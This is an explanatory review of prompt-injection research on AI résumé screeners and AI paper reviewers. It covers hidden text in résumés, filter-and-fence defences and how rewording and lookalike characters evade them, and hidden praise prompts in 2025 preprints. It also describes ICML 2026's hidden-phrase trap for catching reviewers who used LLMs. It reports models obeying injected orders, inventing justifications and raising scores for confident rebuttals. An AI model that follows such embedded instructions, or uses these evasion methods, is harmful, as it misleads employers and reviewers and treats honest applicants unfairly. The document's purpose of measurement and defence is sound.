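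In their averages, injected text was most effective in fields such as the candidate's name or current position on six of the twelve model settings, at the end of the résumé on four, and at the start of the "About" section on two. This contradicts their conclusion that the end of the résumé consistently works best. An employer who checks only the end would miss text in the places that worked best on the other eight settings.

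The most worrying result is that manipulation raised the ratings of clearly unsuitable candidates. Three people with experience of hiring for software jobs rated 61 pairs as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. All three agreed on only 20 pairs, and in 19 of those they rated the candidate not a match. The models rated 5.3% of these 19 candidates as potential or strong matches without manipulation, and 42.2% with it, when averaged over models, attacks and positions. The sample is small, but a recruiter would almost certainly have rejected these candidates.

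### Honest applicants rejected by the defence

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a rule in the prompt to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. The second was extra training, in which they inserted unrelated instructions into 10,000 ordinary conversations and trained the model to point these out instead of following them.

| Defence | Order | Keywords | Invented job | False requirements | Unmanipulated candidates accepted |
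|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 18.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 16.0% | 12.3% | 24.5% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The 46.2% acceptance rate matches the one the study gives elsewhere for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, so the whole table probably describes only that model.

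With both defences, the model rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants manipulate their résumés, split equally among the kinds of attack. The two defences would stop about 26 successful manipulations but would also turn away about 1,900 honest applicants, more than 70 for every manipulation prevented. Some of those applicants may be poor candidates whom the model should have rejected anyway, but nothing suggests that the defences rejected them for that reason.

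The rule requires the model to both assess the candidate and punish cheating. A small model that is poor at recognising cheating will punish people who haven't cheated. A defence that only stops the text from influencing the score doesn't require the model to accuse anyone.

### Filters and a fence

*ResumeShield*, Barach's open-source defence, works this way. It processes a résumé in four stages before the model receives it:

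1. It keeps only the text that a web browser would display, which removes hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Both tricks can break up a phrase so that a filter doesn't recognise it.
3. It searches for known instruction phrases and replaces them with a note that something was removed.
4. It puts the remaining text between two markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This is the "fence", a simple form of channel separation. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't close the fence early.

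Barach tested the stages on 104 synthetic documents, of which 32 were clean and 72 contained an order to the screener. The 72 documents used nine ways of delivering the order, with eight documents for each. Half of the orders used familiar phrases, and half were reworded to get past the filter.

| Stages in use | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Phrase filter only | 44 |
| Hidden-text removal only | 24 |
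| All three filters | 12 |
| Fence only | 0 |
| All three filters and the fence | 0 |

The simulated screener's rule determined both the 72 successes without the fence and the zero with it. The screener looks for orders only outside the marked regions, so no order inside the fence could succeed, however persuasive it might be to a real model. Barach acknowledges that a commercial model would respect the fence only partly and calls tests on such models the most valuable next step.

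The other numbers also follow from how the corpus was built, but they show what each filter misses. Removing hidden text stops six of the nine delivery methods and leaves 24 documents, which contain either a plainly visible order or one disguised with unusual characters. The phrase filter alone misses all 36 rewordings, plus eight familiar phrases disguised with unusual characters. Rewording an order is enough to get it past a list of phrases, so the 12 attacks that remain after all three filters are the rewordings among those 24 documents.

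Barach argues that attackers can reword their text to evade the phrase detector but have to leave it visible, where a recruiter may read it, because hiding it sets off another detector. The four documents that his detectors missed all contained visible, reworded instructions. The argument works for blatant instructions but is weaker for the descriptive sentence in the ranking experiment, which would look like ordinary boasting on a résumé and still moved a candidate up four places on DeepSeek.

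Barach concludes that separation is better than filtering, but every attack in his benchmark was an instruction to the model. Most of the hidden text in hireEZ's résumés was data injection, which separation doesn't stop. Removing hidden text stops both kinds. For the mixture that employers receive, this simple filter probably helps more than separation, and it doesn't depend on how the model responds. However, *ResumeShield* doesn't yet handle PDFs. Most résumés are PDFs, and the format offers more places to hide text.

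### The fence on real models

Roy and colleagues have since tested channel separation on four real models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They inserted three kinds of text into résumés: an order to shortlist the candidate, a false claim that someone had authorised an exception, and a request to accept related experience in place of the required kind. They compared an unprotected prompt with four protected versions. One only warned the model that a résumé is never a source of instructions. The other three each combined this warning with one change to the résumé: markers around it, a symbol in place of every space, or an encoding that the model had to decode.

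Without protection, three of the four models frequently followed the injected instructions. Roy and colleagues summarise the benefit of protection as a fall from about 96% to below 6%, but the result depended heavily on the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every observed attack. Combining the warning with symbols between words made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro follow the instructions much less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them.

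Mu and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, and false requirements still succeeded 53% to 66% of the time after they added their anti-cheating rule. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, so their results aren't directly comparable. The wording of the defence may explain part of the gap, since Mu and colleagues' prompt told the model to punish cheats, while the other study's prompt told it which text had authority.

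The same distinction matters for people inside the company. When a user without permission asked the models to waive a requirement and shortlist someone, the models complied 65% of the time if the prompt contained only the hiring rule. That fell to 6% when the prompt also stated who could make exceptions, and to about 1% when it marked the user's words as well. The software supplied the user's identity separately, so users could not gain authority by typing that they were administrators. Authorised administrators could still make exceptions, which three of the four models always carried out.

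Roy and colleagues didn't measure whether the protections changed the ratings of honest résumés. This is a serious gap, given the losses that Mu's defences caused. Putting a symbol between every pair of words could plausibly make a résumé harder for some models to assess.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these résumé studies let an attacker try repeatedly and learn from the results. Work on other tasks suggests that doing so makes attacks much more successful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. One was Spotlighting, the family of marking methods that includes putting symbols between words. The other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. With a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. With an automated search that adapted to each defence, it was above 95% for both. Human testers also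 found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

Markers alone may offer little protection even against fixed attacks. In the agent tests of *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), markers lowered the success rate of the strongest attack on one model from 26.5% to only 23.3%, while repeating the user's request lowered it to 14.8%.

Job applicants are in a weaker position than these attackers because they usually submit once and never learn their score. hireEZ also found no machine-optimised text in its files. But an applicant can practise on a public model, and a company that sells résumé services could learn from thousands of submissions. The 95% figure is better read as what a determined attacker could achieve than as an estimate of what applicants achieve now.

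Other defences try to filter by meaning or to train the separation into the model. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that looks for passages unrelated to the task. In its test, the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked and planted two passages on the same topic as the document. On Llama-3.1-70B, the filter let through 4.8% of these attacks, while two defences that relied on prompt instructions let through 61% and 80%. In longer documents, the filter let through 23.2%. The task was answering questions about a text. Résumés would probably be harder to filter, because a sentence praising the candidate is always on topic.

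*LTBD* (2026) trains special markers that a model learns to associate with trusted and untrusted text. Attackers who forged the markers succeeded at most 0.48% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. The training had included the same kinds of forgery, so this is weak evidence of how the defence would handle an attack that its designers hadn't thought of. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), attackers with full access to the model broke two of the best-known earlier trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign, with success rates of up to 85–95%. An applicant has such access only if the employer uses a model that anyone can download.

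### Newer models and longer reasoning

None of the résumé experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from the test by Roy and colleagues, in which most of the recent open models still followed instructions injected into résumés when the prompt didn't guard against them. The basic weakness therefore persists in models newer than GPT-4o-mini and the small models in the earlier studies, but there is no good reason to expect the same rank gains or success rates on current systems.

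Newer models are also not necessarily safer. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-5 at minimal reasoning was more than twice as easy to manipulate as the older GPT-4o mini. With more reasoning, the success rates of attacks on GPT-5 Mini fell from about 95% at the minimal setting to about 20% at the high one. But reasoning takes time and money, so an employer with thousands of résumés has a motive to turn it down.

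Reasoning can also make a successful attack more convincing. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3 30B on three applicants for a data science job. The weakest had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Both versions preferred a candidate with a relevant PhD at first. After a hidden instruction was added to the cashier's résumé, both recommended the cashier. The standard version's recommendation cited invented Python experience, which a recruiter could have checked. The reasoning version's justification was that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. When a more complicated instruction required absurd arguments, the reasoning version copied some of the instruction's wording into its recommendation, which revealed the attack. This was a case study without repeated trials, so it shows that such failures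 can happen but not how often.

These explanations may help catch a flipped decision. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The manipulation reversed 93 of them, and in all 93 the model's justification had a new problem, such as a claim that the candidate met a requirement when the résumé showed otherwise. New problems appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. An employer could compare the stated reasons with the visible résumé before acting on a recommendation. That check would have exposed the invented Python experience, but probably not the argument about speaking German, because the cashier was a native speaker.

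## Research papers that carry instructions for AI reviewers

In 2025, researchers made news for hiding text in their papers that instructed any LLM processing them to praise the work. Job applicants who hide text mostly hide lists of skills rather than instructions.

Peer review is the check a paper goes through before a journal or conference publishes it. Other researchers read the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and usually give it a score. In computer science the leading venues are conferences, and nearly all the evidence below comes from three large machine learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. Several people review each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews and makes a decision. ICLR's reviewers have chosen from six scores: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A 5 is a weak vote to reject, a 6 is a weak vote to accept, and an 8 is a clear vote to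 accept.

A hidden instruction has no effect unless someone gives the paper to an LLM. Reviewers often do, whether or not the rules allow it. Lin cites an estimate that LLMs substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a later *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools during peer review.

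### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the server arXiv. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small type.

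Lin repeated the search on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two made both requests. The other three outlined the whole review, including strengths to stress and a few trivial faults to mention. The same wording kept appearing, so the authors had probably copied it from one another. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The idea may have spread from a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested it to people getting harsh reviews from LLMs.

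These counts are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Lin searched for typical phrases, so the search would find copied instructions but miss those with original wording. It would also miss data injection, so finding none among the 18 papers doesn't show that it is rare. Lin found no instructions on four other preprint servers or in published papers. This is consistent with the practice having begun among computer scientists, but authors elsewhere may also have removed the instructions from their files.

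### Misconduct or a trap

The authors who spoke to reporters disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw their paper from ICML 2025. A professor at Waseda defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Some outsiders sympathised, including Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, who called the trick brilliant. He had once received a review that still contained a chatbot's phrase "a revised version of your review".

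In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025, the conference's organisers call it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt intended to win a favourable review from an LLM. ICML 2025 had banned reviewers from writing reviews with LLMs, but the organisers say that this doesn't excuse the misconduct, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They allow hidden prompts meant to detect LLM use. Conference organisers have since adopted this method themselves, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

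The hidden text doesn't fit the Waseda professor's defence that it was a trap. A trap has to make an LLM's review recognisable to the author, and a request for praise doesn't do that, because an LLM's glowing review looks much like a person's. Lin points out that an honest trap could have asked for a review of some other paper, and that all the prompts found served their authors' interests. However, Lin calls the practice "questionable", a milder judgement than ICML's, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

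ICML's penalty was mild. The organisers learned of the problem after they had decided which papers to accept, and a preliminary search found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers. They let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board. ICML received more than 10,000 submissions that year, so if it accepted even a fifth of them, a handful would be well under 1% of the accepted papers.

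### Prompts that failed and prompts that worked

The first careful test suggested that hidden prompts don't improve a paper's scores. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, took five prompts from Lin's list, hid each one in two papers that ICLR had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for reviews. They used four different review requests and repeated each combination ten times. The prompts had no measurable effect on the scores. In an earlier trial with one of the prompts, GPT-4o kept listing weaknesses even though the hidden text told it not to. When the researchers asked about the text, GPT-4o's reply indicated that it had received it.

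The team then wrote stronger prompts for three things an author might want from an LLM reviewer, and tested them on 26 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2023 and 2024. Four researchers (an associate professor and three PhD students) each wrote the review request they would give an LLM if they were short of time. The team entered every query by hand, as a hurried reviewer would, with more than 6,000 on GPT-4o alone.

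An author might want to stop the LLM from reviewing at all. For this, the team hid a message suggesting that the user was in personal distress, and GPT-4o responded to that every time instead of writing a review. An author might want proof that a reviewer used an LLM. An instruction to swap certain letters for lookalikes from another alphabet left its mark in 78% of GPT-4o's reviews, and an instruction to mention an irrelevant theorem worked in 35%, more often when the paper was theoretical. Finally, an author might want a better score:

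| Model | Papers | No hidden text | Request for the highest scores | Model told that it wants to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

Unlike the prompts in real papers, the new ones were worded as preferences or a role, so they didn't contradict the reviewer's request, and they began with a formatting marker of the kind developers use to label a user's words. For the lookalike letters, success fell from an average of more than 90% to almost nothing on the two papers where the team removed the marker. The team didn't repeat that comparison for the requests for high scores, so it is unclear how much the marker contributed there.

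ICLR had rejected all 26 papers, but GPT-4o gave them an average score of 7.9 with no hidden text (first column). A reviewer who copied that score would already have been voting to accept. Hidden text raised the average to 9.8, which made the recommendation stronger but, for most of these papers, can't have changed it from reject to accept.

### When the model accepts almost everything

Keuper (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, finding that very simple injections are highly effective. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions, either unchanged or with two plain sentences added. The added sentences either called the paper good and asked for high scores or called it bad and asked for low ones. The figures below are the percentage of papers that received a score of 6 or more.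 In the human reviews, 43% of scores were that high.

| Model | No injection | Praise | Criticism | Invalid scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
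| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Seven of the ten models rated papers more generously than the human reviewers did, most by a wide margin, even though the prompt said that ICLR accepts less than a quarter of papers and that a paper must be outstanding. Keuper's abstract reports acceptance rates above 95% "in many models", but only two of the ten reached that level. The three strictest models often gave scores that aren't on ICLR's scale, usually a 4, so their low acceptance rates may reflect trouble using the review form as much as stricter scoring.

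A hidden request for praise has little effect on a model that already accepts most papers, because it can change the decision only for papers the model would otherwise have rejected. Those were 6% of papers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% with GPT-5 mini. Both models reached a 100% acceptance rate, so the smaller gain doesn't show which is harder to manipulate. Injected criticism is a more revealing test because the scores had a long way to fall, and it reduced the acceptance rate to zero on five models. No author would hide an attack on their own paper, but the result shows that injected text can completely control a model even when a request for praise barely changes the outcome.

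The same ceiling explains part of what Collu and colleagues found, because GPT-4o gave their two test papers average scores of about 8 before they added any prompts. It can't explain everything, since their own prompts raised those scores to between 9 and 10.

### One model, three answers

Three studies tested GPT-5 mini, so comparing them can show what matters besides the choice of model. In Keuper's test, injected praise made it accept every paper. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave it 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, with an instruction closely modelled on those in the preprints. The average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21, and the kinds of strengths and weaknesses in the reviews hardly changed. Li and colleagues used a similar instruction on 898 papers, and it raised only 7% to 8% of GPT-5 mini's low-scoring papers to an 8 or better.

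Some of the gap comes from the cutoff, since Keuper counted a 6 as acceptance. The wording of the hidden instruction also matters. When Zhu and colleagues hid a specific instruction to give a perfect score, GPT-5 mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, a score it had never given before. An instruction to mention only one weakness also worked in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o mini followed these instructions far more often, 57% of the time for the perfect score and 81% for the single weakness.

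The position of the text is probably the largest difference. For this test, Keuper put the sentences directly before the paper's text in the message to the model, rather than hiding them in a PDF. A reviewer would type their own comment in the same place, so little marks the sentences as untrustworthy. The other two teams put the order inside the paper. Keuper's 100% is therefore close to the upper limit for injected text, and a real author should expect less.

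### What the 2026 benchmark adds

Li and colleagues tested 12 models released by five companies between July 2024 and May 2026. They inserted a prompt once at the start of each paper, using almost the same words as the most common prompt in the 2025 preprints. The results show that prompts like those in the preprints can work on some models, with effects ranging from overwhelming to almost none.

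They report success only for papers that a model had first scored below 8. Multiplying that success rate by the share of papers below 8 gives the share of all papers that crossed the line:

| Model | ICLR 2025: below 8 at first | Of those, raised to 8 or more | Share of all ICLR 2025 papers | Share of all NeurIPS 2022 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 15% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 65.3% | 9% | 32% |
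| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 62.6% | 8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.3% | 7.0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4% | 26.5% | 3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction in most of the cases where it could make a difference, but ICLR 2025 had few such cases. GPT-5.4 almost never followed it. For the models in the low single digits, some of the change may be ordinary variation between two runs on the same paper.

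That suspicion is stronger for the written criticism. Li and colleagues also counted how often a review contained fewer negative points when the paper carried the hidden instruction, and they interpret this as a softening of tone. For ICLR 2025, this happened in 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's reviews, but also in 34% of GPT-5.4's and 40% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, even though the scores from those two models hardly moved. If the hidden instruction were the main cause, the models that ignored it when scoring should have shown this much less often.

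Leniency also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored about half a point lower than they did on both sets of ICLR papers. Nearly all the models produced less criticism of unclear writing than human reviewers did, and several produced more criticism of missing details that another team would need to reproduce the work. An unclearly written paper may therefore do better with an LLM than with a human reviewer, even if it contains no hidden instructions.

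### The reviewer's request

A reviewer's instructions to the model can affect a paper's score more than a hidden prompt does, and the author who hides the prompt doesn't know what those instructions will be. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review the same ICLR papers under three sets of instructions. With a plain request, 66% of papers got an 8. That fell to 50% when the model also received sample papers illustrating each score, and to 7% when it was told to act as the harshest member of the committee and assume that most submissions are mediocre. The average score fell by 1.5 points, from about 7.3 to 5.8, whereas the hidden prompt in their main test had raised scores by 0.35.

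Lin noticed something similar in an informal test with Gemini, where hidden prompts made no difference once the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments. But asking for harsh reviews doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5 mini gave 73% of the papers a score of 6, which is little help to an area chair who has to choose between them.

### What the software extracts from the PDF

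Everything so far assumes that the hidden text reaches the model. Keuper tested this separately by putting white text and tiny text into a PDF and passing it through common tools. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a widely used text-extraction program, received both. Google's Gemini website received neither, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. If so, white text would not have affected a review produced through that website, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every paper when Keuper supplied the praise directly.

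Collu and colleagues got a different result in the same year. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected a hidden word in their file when asked about it, and their hidden prompts then changed its scores. The two teams hid their text with different tools, and Google may have changed the service between the tests. Either way, authors and conferences can't count on a particular chatbot missing hidden text.

Reading the page as an image can introduce errors into the text, but it also defeats a better disguise. Zhu et al. and Li et al. both used a doctored font that makes the stored instruction appear on the page as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. The text is neither white nor tiny, so it would pass the size and colour tests that caught most of the hidden text in résumés. Comparing the page image with the extracted text would still expose it.

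### Persuasion in plain sight

Some ways of influencing an AI reviewer don't need to be hidden. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected and the rest from three levels of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10, first in its original form and then with one thing changed.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
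|---|---|---|
| Model told that the paper is from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Model told that it is from a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident reply to the review, with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Coming from a prestigious group helped a paper less than coming from an unknown one hurt it. Authors would have trouble exploiting this, because the researchers put the information in the model's instructions, which authors don't control, and many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. The effect matters more for fairness, since a model that learns or guesses where a paper comes from could mark down an unknown group's paper for no good reason.

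Bold wording lowered the scores slightly on both models. Cautious wording lowered them more than bold wording did on Gemini, and by about the same amount on GPT 5.1. Versions in neutral wording scored about the same as the originals, so the penalty for caution seems to come from the caution itself, not from rewriting the paper's key claims. That is awkward for science, where authors are supposed to admit what they don't know.

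Rebuttals, the replies that many conferences let authors send to reviewers before the final decision, raised scores the most. Wang and colleagues generated rebuttals that insisted the review was mistaken but offered no evidence, and no paper's score went down. They put the share of papers that gained at 81% in the text and 89% in a chart caption. They describe the models as sycophantic, although the rebuttals were confident rather than flattering. The experiment did not compare these rebuttals with polite or well-supported ones, so it's hard to tell whether the models were yielding to confidence or tend to raise a score whenever an author objects.

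It is also debatable whether all of this is manipulation. A hidden instruction has no honest purpose in a paper submitted for review, except perhaps as a trap for reviewers who use AI. But authors have always chosen their words to make a good impression, and a rule against confident rebuttals would be impossible to enforce.

### What the AI's review decides

When a reviewer privately pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the answer, the area chair sees what looks like an ordinary human review, and its score counts as much as any other. Suppose three people give a paper 5, 6 and 6, and a fourth submits the chatbot's score. If instructions in the paper raise that score from 6 to 8, the average rises from 5.75 to 6.25, which could settle a borderline case. A shift of 0.35 in the chatbot's score, like the one Zhu and colleagues measured, would move the average by less than 0.1.

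An author who hides instructions in a paper also has to be lucky enough to get a reviewer who gives the paper to an LLM. Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that at least 15.8% of the reviews at one ICLR conference were AI-assisted. If those reviews were distributed at random, about half of all papers with four reviewers would have had at least one. But many of these reviewers may only have used an LLM to polish their own draft, in which case the LLM never received the paper's hidden text. The same research found that scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers, and that AI-assisted reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. If that estimate is right, the leniency of LLMs has already changed acceptance decisions, even without hidden text.

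The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an official AI-written review. According to Wang and colleagues, the conference had over 23,000 valid submissions, and in the first round the AI review supplemented two human ones. Lin describes the AI reviews as containing a synopsis, a check of the literature and a technical critique, but no score. Area chairs and senior committee members saw them first, and authors and reviewers saw them later. The AI reviews also didn't count as votes, so an instruction to award a 10 would achieve nothing. An instruction to leave out weaknesses could still help an author if it kept the AI review from mentioning a serious flaw that both human reviewers had missed.

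When a conference runs the AI centrally, the organisers can clean every file before the model receives it and keep the paper separate from their instructions, which a hurried reviewer with a chatbot is unlikely to do. But if an author found a prompt that got through, it would probably work in any paper submitted to the conference. None of the experiments above tested AAAI's system.

In 2025, ICLR made more modest use of AI by having an LLM comment on about 20,000 human-written reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The organisers of another 2025 conference, Agents4Science, planned to have AI systems as both the main authors and the reviewers. A successful injection would matter most in that arrangement, because fewer people would also be judging the paper.

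### Whether a hidden prompt has ever won an acceptance

No paper is known to have been accepted because of a hidden prompt. The closest cases are the papers with hidden prompts that were accepted at ICML 2025, but ICML doesn't claim that the prompts helped them, and it didn't mention in its statement whether any of their reviewers had used an LLM. Those papers might have been accepted anyway. Showing otherwise would require evidence that a reviewer gave the file to an LLM, that the hidden text raised the score, and that the higher score changed the area chair's mind. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a change in an AI reviewer's score in an experiment does not by itself show an effect on a conference's decision.

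There is slightly better evidence that authors have lost conference places because of hidden prompts. Several of the teams exposed in 2025 withdrew their papers from conferences. Philosophy News also relays an anonymous author's account of a desk rejection, meaning the organisers turned the paper down without sending it to reviewers. The author had added a hidden prompt without asking the co-authors. The conference's rules didn't explicitly forbid this, and the author learned it was a problem only when the paper was rejected for "scientific misconduct".

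## Hidden instructions used to catch reviewers at ICML 2026

In 2025, ICML called it misconduct for authors to hide prompts in their papers to get praise from LLMs. A year later, its organisers hid their own instructions in the papers they sent out for review, telling any LLM that processed a paper to leave a mark in its review. The organisers could then identify reviewers who had used an LLM after agreeing not to.

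The injected text had to work on whatever chatbots thousands of reviewers used. It led ICML to reject 497 papers.

### Two policies for one conference

Before the conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred to be able to use them. That survey had only 74 replies, but it convinced the organisers that a single rule would alienate many people whichever way it went. They wrote two:

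- Policy A bans LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- Policy B lets reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They may not ask it to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper or allow Policy B, and reviewers could state a preference. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. A paper whose authors required Policy A went only to reviewers under Policy A, while other papers could have reviewers under both policies. Reviewers whose own papers required Policy A had to be willing to follow it when reviewing.

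*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organisers co-wrote, reports that authors required Policy A for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and 50% would accept either. The organisers assigned most of the flexible reviewers to Policy A, so 63% of reviewers worked under a ban that they had accepted, though few had asked for it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) write in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. ICML's review form also made reviewers affirm that they had followed their policy, and warned that violating it could get their own papers rejected.

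### Two phrases out of 170,000

The method came from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of that paper's authors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair. It had four steps:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to anyone reading the page, that told an LLM to use both phrases in its review.
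4. They searched each finished review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match.

The number of possible pairs shows how unlikely a coincidence is. There are 170,000 choices for the first phrase and 169,999 for the second, but this counts each pair twice, once in each order:

(170,000 × 169,999) / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion.

The chance of drawing any given pair is therefore about 1 in 14.4 billion, which is lower than the 1 in 10 billion the organisers quote.

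The chance of a false accusation is higher, because an honest review can contain several phrases from the dictionary and ICML checked tens of thousands of reviews. A review with *m* listed phrases contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and any of them could be the pair drawn for that paper. Eight phrases make 28 pairs. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A contained eight, the chances of a false match would add up to at most

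53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001.

This is a family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one honest review in the whole set. The organisers report the same figure, 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. They don't say how many listed phrases the reviews contained, so the eight only illustrates how the figure could arise. If 1 in 10,000 had been the error rate for each review rather than for the whole set, ICML could have expected about five false accusations.

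A shorter list of phrases would have risked flagging honest reviews. Rao and colleagues searched 28,028 ICLR 2024 reviews for 1,000 rare technical terms and found that the average review contained 4.7 of them. If ICML had drawn one phrase per paper from that list, about 250 honest reviews out of 53,000 would have matched by chance.

The random draw also protects honest reviewers who happen to write like a chatbot. A detector that looks for typical chatbot wording can accuse the same person again and again. The ICML organisers drew the phrases without regard to how anyone writes, and they didn't use general AI-text detectors.

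But the error rate covers only coincidental matches, not reviewers who find the hidden text and quote it, so a person checked each match. A match also doesn't show what the reviewer used the LLM for. Someone who read the paper closely and then had a chatbot tidy up the review, with the PDF attached, could get the same flag as someone who never opened the paper. The organisers acknowledge this and say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions.

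### From 795 reviews to 497 papers

| What the organisers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews under Policy A that contained both phrases | 795 |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Of those, reciprocal reviewers for papers still under review | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497 |
| Reviewers removed from the pool | 51 |

The reviews outnumber the reviewers because ICML aimed to give each person five or six papers, and some people used an LLM on more than one. The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. If more than half of a person's reviews contained the phrases, the organisers deleted the rest too and removed the reviewer.

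ICML requires most submissions to name one of their authors as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers in return. The organisers rejected a paper if its reciprocal reviewer had broken Policy A. Of the reviewers caught breaking the policy, 398 held that role for an active submission and 108 didn't. Several papers could name the same reviewer, so the organisers rejected more than 398 papers.

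The organisers' first announcement attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. They corrected the number of reviewers to 398 on 26 March 2026. The number of rejected papers didn't change.

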